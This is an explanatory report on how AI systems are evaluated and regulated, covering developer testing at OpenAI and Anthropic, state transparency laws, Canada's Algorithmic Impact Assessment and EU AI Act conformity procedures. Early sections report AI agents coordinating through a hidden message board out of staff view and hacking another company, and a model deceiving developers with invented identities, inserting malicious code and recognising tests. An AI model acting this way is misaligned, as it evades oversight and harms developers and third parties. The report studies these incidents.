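In September, OpenAI's staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had seen it, which an outside examiner would have struggled to do. OpenAI also has a process that can block a model from internal use until it passes an alignment evaluation, a test for behaviour its makers did not intend. The company monitors everything that Astra and similar models do internally, including their "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

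Outside evaluators usually see less of a model than its developer does. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined it through the ordinary programming interface, with some additional information from Anthropic.

Speed matters because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and cancelled its successor within the same month. A three-month audit would have produced a report on a model that OpenAI was already trying to replace. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it cited more frequent improvements as its reason for building automated tests that staff can rerun often, alongside slower examinations by experts. On expertise, GovAI told NTIA in 2023 that few people were competent to audit the most advanced models, and many of those people probably work for the developers.

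But a developer can have all this access and fail to use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know existed. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only what it considered its riskiest work. It paused training for two weeks and widened its monitoring, but only after its agents had damaged another company.

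### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as open to everyone, with strong biological and cyber safeguards. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

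The evidence included an exercise that Anthropic had also run with Opus 5.5. This time the graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Claude, up from 8.4. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other scenario, about rare earths, 14 of 16 thought so. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

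Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects to the procedure behind it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks an improvement of this size is unlikely to have put the model over the CB-2 threshold, and says the procedure usually leads to good decisions. But Mowshowitz says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and then decides by feel whether they have gone up enough. The card doesn't make clear what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a large improvement that followed a series of small ones.

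Anthropic could reply that no single score can show whether a model would help someone invent a weapon. Staff might also learn to train models to score just below a fixed threshold. Experts who weigh several kinds of evidence may well judge better than a formula.

That is a good defence of judgement, but Anthropic could still write down before testing which findings would change its mind, such as a certain feasibility score together with the absence of the errors its conclusion now relies on. This matters more because Anthropic compares the new model with the previous one. If it accepts Opus 5.5 because it is only slightly better than Mythos 5.1, and the next model because it is only slightly better than Opus 5.5, a series of reasonable decisions could lead it past a threshold without any one model seeming to cross it.

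Mowshowitz also rejects the result on AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that it had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which it had measured for Opus 5.5 as a sustained doubling. That decision is compatible with an estimate of 1.9 but not with one of 3. Because 1.9 is so close to a doubling, the result depends heavily on how the company measures the speed-up and what it attributes to AI. Anthropic had also updated this threshold, and the one for novel weapons, as recently as August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but when they do, they change the criteria for assessing their own products.

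### The developer chooses the tests

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how the released model behaves in simulated software projects. According to Jackson, the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It made unsanctioned attacks of this kind at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. These findings are compatible because the jailbreak results concern what users can make the model do, while the institute's tests concern what it does by itself. The jailbreak results alone would make the model seem much safer.

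The institute also noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, although the model attacked some targets it had described as real. Developers testing their own models have the same difficulty. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Developers can also revise safeguards in response to competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which could give a careful developer a reason to relax because another was careless. By August 2026 OpenAI considered its original framework, written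 largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its work that month while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough to continue. Each company was judging different models by its own rules, so the public had no common standard for comparing the two decisions.

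Some system cards include work by outsiders, which the developer may also influence. METR examined Mythos 5.2 without payment and drafted its own summary for the card. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR discloses this arrangement, but readers cannot see from the final text what changed.

Jackson concludes that no private company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough to release, even if the developer of GPT-6.1 decided well. Jackson wants governments to assess models and make that decision. They would need much of the access and expertise that developers now have, so they would probably rely on developers' assessments for part of the evidence.

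Developers could make those assessments easier to challenge by writing a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. It acknowledges that AI safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in older industries. Anthropic's August risk report already resembles a safety case. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so critics can challenge each claim separately. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model,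 so the review is not independent.

### Scores for disclosure

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have measured how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

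The fall is partly due to changes in the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But according to Stanford HAI, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, much more than the average, so stricter indicators probably don't explain the whole fall. The researchers attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency.

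The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The panel judged whether each company's practices seemed adequate, which the Stanford index does not cover, but it relied largely on public documents and what the companies chose to tell it. Neither index can establish that a developer's reported test results are correct.

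### What California and New York require

California has made part of this practice compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds, reduces risks and decides on release. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, which they may include in a system card. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

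SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to verify what it reports. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the summary must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives developers less reason to be thorough than to be accurate, since a true report of an undemanding test would not be a false statement. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify the redactions and keep the complete version for five years.

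New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The act creates a state office to oversee developers but does not require an independent audit either, unlike the 2026 Illinois law.

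Both states leave the thresholds to the developers. OpenAI responded with a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The older Preparedness Framework remains its main guide to severe risks, and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI presents the older framework as going beyond the law in some respects. If so, California's attorney general may find its stricter promises the hardest to enforce, because SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the act.

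## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government gives its departments a single questionnaire with a fixed number of points for each answer, whereas California and New York let frontier developers choose their own thresholds. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete this Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the result before it uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The score determines which safeguards the system needs. The government launched the scheme in 2019 and amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

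The 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so it covers fixed rules and simple statistics as well as AI. The directive was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets administrative rules for federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020 and that play a part in administrative decisions. A chatbot that helps civil servants search their own files would normally fall outside it. The hospital's triage model would also fall outside it, because the directive binds only federal bodies.

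### Who answers, and what they answer

The AIA is a self-assessment because the department that wants the system fills in the form. An assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current official guidance, recommends a team with mixed expertise and requires it to consult the department's lawyers. The team completes the form when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the second version on the government's open-data portal in English and French.

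The form has 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the team reports, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why it wants to automate, and whether the clients include disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain its output, and whether it goes on learning in use |
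| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, dignity and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether it uses personal information, and how sensitive the data are |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to mitigate the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points, and the other 67 are for measures such as data-quality checks, audit trails, privacy protection and a way for people to challenge a decision.

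Data carries slightly more weight than impact. A system that handles many sensitive records for a fairly harmless purpose could therefore score higher than one that uses a few ordinary records to make a harsh decision.

### From the score to the safeguards

The system's level depends on the team's risk points as a percentage of the maximum of 169. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, level III (high) 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) 76% or more.

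The next table lists the main duties at each level. It combines the 2023 directive with the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that officials circulated before the 2025 amendments. The two sources differ mainly at the lower levels.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | None in 2023, a plain-language notice in the draft | Plain-language notice | Notice, with access to published details of the system | As for level III |
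| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to launch | None in 2023, the assistant deputy minister in the draft | As for level I | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

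From level II upwards, the department must also give an explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. Duties at every level include getting legal advice, testing and monitoring the system, and telling people how to challenge a decision.

The greatest change comes between levels II and III. Up to level II, software can refuse someone a benefit without an official looking at the case, but from level III upward an official has to make the decision.

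### What the mitigation score rewards

Good answers on mitigation can lower a system's level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a federal department builds software that sorts claims for a disability benefit, and the team's answers add up to 88 of the 169 risk points. That is 52%, which puts the system in level III. If the team has 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, the system stays in level III. One more point takes the team past 80%, which cuts the risk score by 15% to 74.8 points, or 44%, and moves the system to level II. An official then no longer has to make each final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the launch.

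There is a good case for giving some credit of this kind. A team that completes the form at the start of design learns, while safeguards are still easy to build, that they will reduce its later obligations. A well-protected system is also less dangerous than the same system without protection.

But this credit is all or nothing. A team that raises its mitigation score from 20 points to 60 has probably made its system much safer but gets no deduction, while a team that goes from 61 to 62 gets the full 15%. The deduction also changes the level only for systems not far above a boundary. A system with a raw score of 55% drops from level III to level II, but one with 65% stays in level III whatever its mitigation score.

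The points are also interchangeable. A department that scores zero for consultation can still earn 67 of 77 points, or 87%, and qualify. Some points appear to reward steps that every department must take anyway, such as offering a way to challenge decisions. Most importantly, a team can use points for audit trails and privacy protection to avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker, although neither is a substitute for an official who reads the claim.

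The guidance creates another odd incentive by instructing teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For mitigation questions, this is suitably strict, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, a team that never found out whether its system harms a particular group gets the same score as one that investigated and found no harm.

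Peer reviewers may catch such mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to start by checking the answers against the evidence and confirming the level. But there is no peer review at level I, so a team that underestimates the risk enough to be placed at that level avoids the reviewers most likely to notice the error.

Level I can include systems that affect people's incomes. One example is an employment insurance model that identifies claims that officers need not recalculate because the result would stay the same. If the model is wrong about a claim, the person may not get a correction unless they ask about their file. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model, which a department completed on an older version of the form, show a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department received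 no deduction, but the system was still in level I and needed neither notice nor peer review.

### Which systems have an assessment

The Government of Canada's portal lists the assessments that departments have published. They include one from November 2023 for software that helps process some work permit applications and one from November 2025 for study permit extensions.

That same month the government published its first register of the AI systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 organisations, though Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

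Many of the 409 systems in the register probably need no assessment, so hundreds of assessments are not necessarily missing. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems serve internal purposes and that 44% were still in development. But some internal tools do affect decisions about the public. For example, a border agency tool in the register searches 28 banks of personal data to help flag high-risk travellers. To count the missing assessments, someone would have to work out which systems support administrative decisions, and the entries are often too vague for that. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

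The government does not seem to have had a complete list either. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says that officials compiled the register from existing material, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

Some older systems are exempt from the duty because of their age. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants sent. The department says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. A new tool would not be exempt on those grounds, since the directive covers any technology that assists human judgement, but Chinook is exempt because it predates the April 2020 cut-off.

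### The visa triage assessment

The immigration department did publish an assessment for a different system, which sorts applications for temporary resident visas from people outside Canada. The system places applications in tiers by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on each one without seeing the system's analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

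The department's answers put the system in level II. It reported "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, reasoning that the system only sorts applications and makes only favourable decisions by itself. This answer is reasonable for refusals but weaker for waiting times, because speeding up some applications may leave others further back in the queue. The assessment gives little detail on how routing affects processing or what separates one tier from another.

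The form itself is part of the problem. In the visa assessment, only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) had similarly criticized the assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews, because it left no room to elaborate on yes-or-no answers and gave too little information about the system's training and design for outsiders to recommend improvements. The June 2025 update added more detailed questions and more space for explanations, so newer assessments may be more informative.

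These short answers do not settle whether BSA was right that publication makes assessments less candid, because a department that had to tick boxes would have written little even in a confidential document.

The visa assessment also refers to bias tests, an analysis of effects on different groups, and logs of changes and overrides. It repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public, so readers can learn that the department has a process for testing bias, but often not what the tests found.

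The department said it had consulted academics, the federal privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, among others. The study mentions no consultation with applicants themselves. Lawyers know a good deal about what happens to their clients, but many applicants have no lawyer. The official guide to peer review recommends including people from affected groups "where possible", which leaves the choice to the department.

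Das and colleagues collected more than 3,200 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, of which about 5% concerned these visas. Applicants compared waiting times, guessed how much money they needed to show, and tried to work out why officers had refused them. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours because of his finances, although he had declared C$1,500 for the stop. Another applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but feared that a second refusal would hurt their later chances.

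The Reddit posts show how little the published assessment helps an applicant who wants to understand a refusal, but they are poor evidence about the software. The posters are not typical applicants, and they cannot tell whether the triage system, an officer or a general backlog caused their trouble. The department's rating of the algorithm could be right even if it seems absurd to someone who has waited 400 days.

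### Did any system change?

A published form proves that someone answered the questions, but not that the answers changed how anyone built the system. The obvious test is to compare a department's assessment from the design stage with the one it completes before launch, but the Secretariat asks departments to publish only the later version, as the final result. If that version mentions an audit trail, readers cannot tell whether the team added it because of the questionnaire or had always planned it. The same is true of the visa system's best safeguard, its inability to refuse anyone.

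The peer review of the visa system comes closer to showing an effect on design. The National Research Council, a federal research body, praised the transparency of the department's model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, but recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The directive's requirement for explanations may have contributed to this choice, though the department might have preferred the simpler model anyway. The review focused on modelling methods and covered how officers make decisions in much less detail.

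Peer review is also less independent than an audit by a true third party because the department selects the reviewer and may pay for the work. The Government of Canada lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to choose outsiders, document any fee and pay it to the reviewer's institution where possible. Departments must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, but the government only encourages them to publish their response, so the public may never learn which recommendations they accepted.

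The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found some of the same weaknesses, listing peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the issues to fix. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) asked for comments on further changes.

The 2024 draft proposed several remedies. Before launch, a senior official would approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and compliant, and send it to the Secretariat. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and use these records to fix problems. The records would be much better evidence of change than another completed questionnaire, if outsiders could see them. The government says its June 2025 amendments strengthened monitoring and the accountability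 of senior officials.

### Extending the duty to private companies

Colorado tried to impose a similar duty on private deployers. Its 2024 AI law would have required most organisations that use high-risk systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care to assess the risk of discrimination every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change. The EU asks some deployers for a comparable study of effects on fundamental rights. Colorado's law set no common scoring system and, much as BSA recommended, let deployers keep their assessments private unless the state's attorney general asked for them. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then appear to have dropped the duty in May 2026, before it took effect, in favour of notices, explanations and human review. Publication would also be harder to require of companies than of Canadian departments, because companies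 have trade secrets to protect and fear lawsuits.

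## The EU AI Act: self-declaration or an outside certificate

Unlike Canada's directive, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also binds private companies. It places most duties on the "provider", its word for the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For some systems, the assessment requires a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration.

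The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is products, or safety components of products, for which EU law already requires an outside check, such as many medical devices. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. For both groups, the provider must meet the same requirements. It must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells.

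A provider may also decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but the system then doesn't need a conformity assessment. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

### Article 43 step by step

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision, shows that the procedure depends on the type of system. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Employment is one of the seven Annex III areas in which providers use "internal control", without a notified body. Annex VI describes the work, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces it. The provider takes three steps:

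1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the first employer uses the tool, though public authorities may demand it later.

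Biometrics is the exception in Annex III. Suppose a football club wants cameras at its gates to recognise banned supporters, which is remote biometric identification. The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications are substitute rules the Commission may adopt. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. The provider can choose any notified body unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, in which case a market surveillance authority, a public body that monitors products on sale, carries out the assessment.

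Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can ask for the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. It gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. A successful provider of a biometric system receives a certificate valid for up to four years.

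The third procedure is for products that already have their own safety laws. The hospital's triage model would probably count as a medical device, and European law requires a notified body for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment. That body adds the AI requirements to its usual examination. But Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, an area in which providers normally assess themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, applies the product procedure when the two overlap, so the triage vendor can't choose self-assessment.

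Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check if they apply harmonised standards. A toy maker that adds a high-risk AI component, for example, keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

| | Applicant-ranking software | Face recognition at a stadium | Triage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal group | Annex III, employment | Annex III, biometrics | Medical device, also in Annex III |
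| Who examines it | The provider | A notified body, or the provider alone if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | A notified body |
| CE mark | Letters only | Letters, plus a number if a notified body took part | Letters and number |

A substantial modification requires a new assessment under any of these procedures. Changes do not count as substantial if they stay within a plan the provider wrote in advance for how the system will keep learning after sale. If the triage vendor's original file describes how the model will adjust to each hospital's patients, those adjustments need no new assessment. Extending a model built for adults to children would probably require one.

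### What a buyer can learn from the CE mark

After completing any of the three procedures, the provider itself, not an authority, puts the CE mark on its system, in digital form if necessary. By doing so, it declares that the product meets the EU laws that require the mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters. A hospital that sees a number on the triage model can look up the body and ask what it examined, while an employer who sees only "CE" on the applicant-ranking software must rely on the vendor's declaration.

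The declaration of conformity is more informative. It identifies the system, lists the harmonised standards the provider used and, where relevant, names the notified body and its certificate. The provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, even when a notified body has approved the system. For most Annex III systems, anyone can read it in an EU database. The list of standards is especially useful to an employer, because a vendor may have followed a standard for its management procedures but none for accuracy or bias.

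Neither document gives the hospital an error rate. The Act sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a triage model can carry a CE mark with a number whether it recognises 95% of urgent patients or 90%. The provider must state the model's accuracy in the instructions for use. A notified body will have examined the evidence for that figure, but the evidence comes from the patients in the vendor's file, who may differ from the hospital's.

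### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to do a separate study of their own use of an AI system, because the provider can't foresee everything its customers will do. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do the study for nearly all Annex III systems. So must any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to study its use of the triage model because triage is on the Annex III list. A city government that ranks job applicants with software would also have to do a study, but an ordinary private employer with the same software would not.

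Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the people and groups likely to be affected, and the specific harms they might suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. Public bodies also enter a summary in the EU database, although law-enforcement and migration entries are not public. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the European one produces no score, and no answer triggers a particular safeguard. A hospital could report that patients with poor language skills might wait longer, describe a weak remedy, and still comply with Article 27.

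Deployers may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's own. The omnibus also lets them refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessments that privacy law already requires. This avoids duplicate work on privacy, but it could encourage deployers to write little about harms unrelated to personal data, such as the loss of nursing posts. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, must produce a template, and much will depend on whether it requires details of the local setting.

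### Why harmonised standards decide so much

The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may use another method but must prove that it is good enough.

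For biometric systems, standards also determine whether the provider needs a notified body. This makes sense if outside examiners are needed mainly to interpret vague requirements, but less sense if they are needed because companies may judge themselves leniently. A provider can, after all, also be lenient about whether it has followed a standard.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. If a draft passes the enquiry, the stage at which national members and stakeholders comment, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments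 for the next version. Providers get a standard sooner, but it may contain faults already pointed out in the comments.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard for providers' quality management systems. In July, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything". The Commission's listing gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, has no such legal effect under the Act. The European Parliament's researchers found that all the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development as of October.

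A provider can therefore show that its testing procedures meet a harmonised standard, but no harmonised standard sets how accurate or unbiased the result must be. If the high-risk rules applied today, the maker of the stadium cameras would need a notified body, because EN 18286 does not cover the requirements for the system itself. The applicant-ranking company would still assess itself and would have considerable freedom to decide what the requirements mean.

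The standards bodies are private associations, but the European Commission reviews each standard against the Act before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*. The earlier stages are harder for outsiders to follow. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, an organisation preparing a report on AI standards asked the Commission which transparency rules applied to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on their AI committee were. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in this work. Her request concerns the substance of the law, because the people on such a committee may end up deciding how much bias a hiring tool may show.

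### New dates and too few certifiers

The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union said it did this because of delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

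No provider has to complete a conformity assessment under the Act yet. The omnibus sets no separate date for a system in both groups, so the triage vendor would be wise to prepare for the earlier of the two groups' dates.

Systems already on sale get further relief. A vendor that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A vendor of applicant-ranking software therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards, even useful ones.

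Notified bodies also have to be ready in time. Probably few had been designated under the AI Act by mid-2026, because many countries had not set up the authorities that designate them, though no official total seems to be available. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine of the 27 member states that had named both national authorities the Act requires, one to designate notified bodies and one to police the market. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports concern among certifiers that the delay could slow approval of AI medical devices.

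The omnibus offers a temporary solution for products. The roughly 50 bodies that already certify medical devices may assess the AI in those devices if their existing designation shows that they meet the Act's main requirements for independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If many wait until then, national authorities will have about six months to process the applications before the Act's rules for medical devices take effect.

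### Should most providers certify themselves?

According to the Act's preamble, self-assessment is appropriate as a starting point for most of Annex III because existing certifiers have experience in product safety, while a hiring tool poses different risks. A body that knows how to test a pacemaker may not know how to tell whether software treats older applicants fairly. The EU's data protection authorities had disagreed in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft law, asking for outside assessment as the general rule for high-risk AI.

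Cost is the weakest argument for self-assessment, at least on the Commission's figures. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, might cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated a far higher cost for an audit, but neither estimate is based on experience with the Act.

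The capacity argument is much stronger, as it was in the American debate over compulsory audits, because a handful of notified bodies would struggle to examine every educational, hiring and credit system by December 2027. Speed matters too, since each substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a company that must wait months for approval may put off repairing a fault. These are good reasons to delay an outside check, but the conflict of interest remains, because the applicant-ranking vendor earns nothing from its system until the vendor itself decides that the system has passed.

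The declaration has legal consequences, but they deter only companies that expect somebody to check. A provider that fails in its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. In June 2026, it was not yet clear in most member states who would do the checking.

The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven Annex III areas. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must take into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Providers' declarations will all be favourable, so they won't show how well internal control works. To find out, authorities would have to take a sample of files, repeat some of the tests and publish how often the provider was wrong.

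A notified body does not remove the conflict of interest either, since the provider normally chooses and pays it. The omnibus takes away the provider's choice for some systems under the AI Office's supervision, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is still paid directly by the provider.

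### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a European certificate involved silicone breast implants, which the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system, so the implants carried the CE mark. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV had visited the factory repeatedly, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

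Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not buying enough of the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

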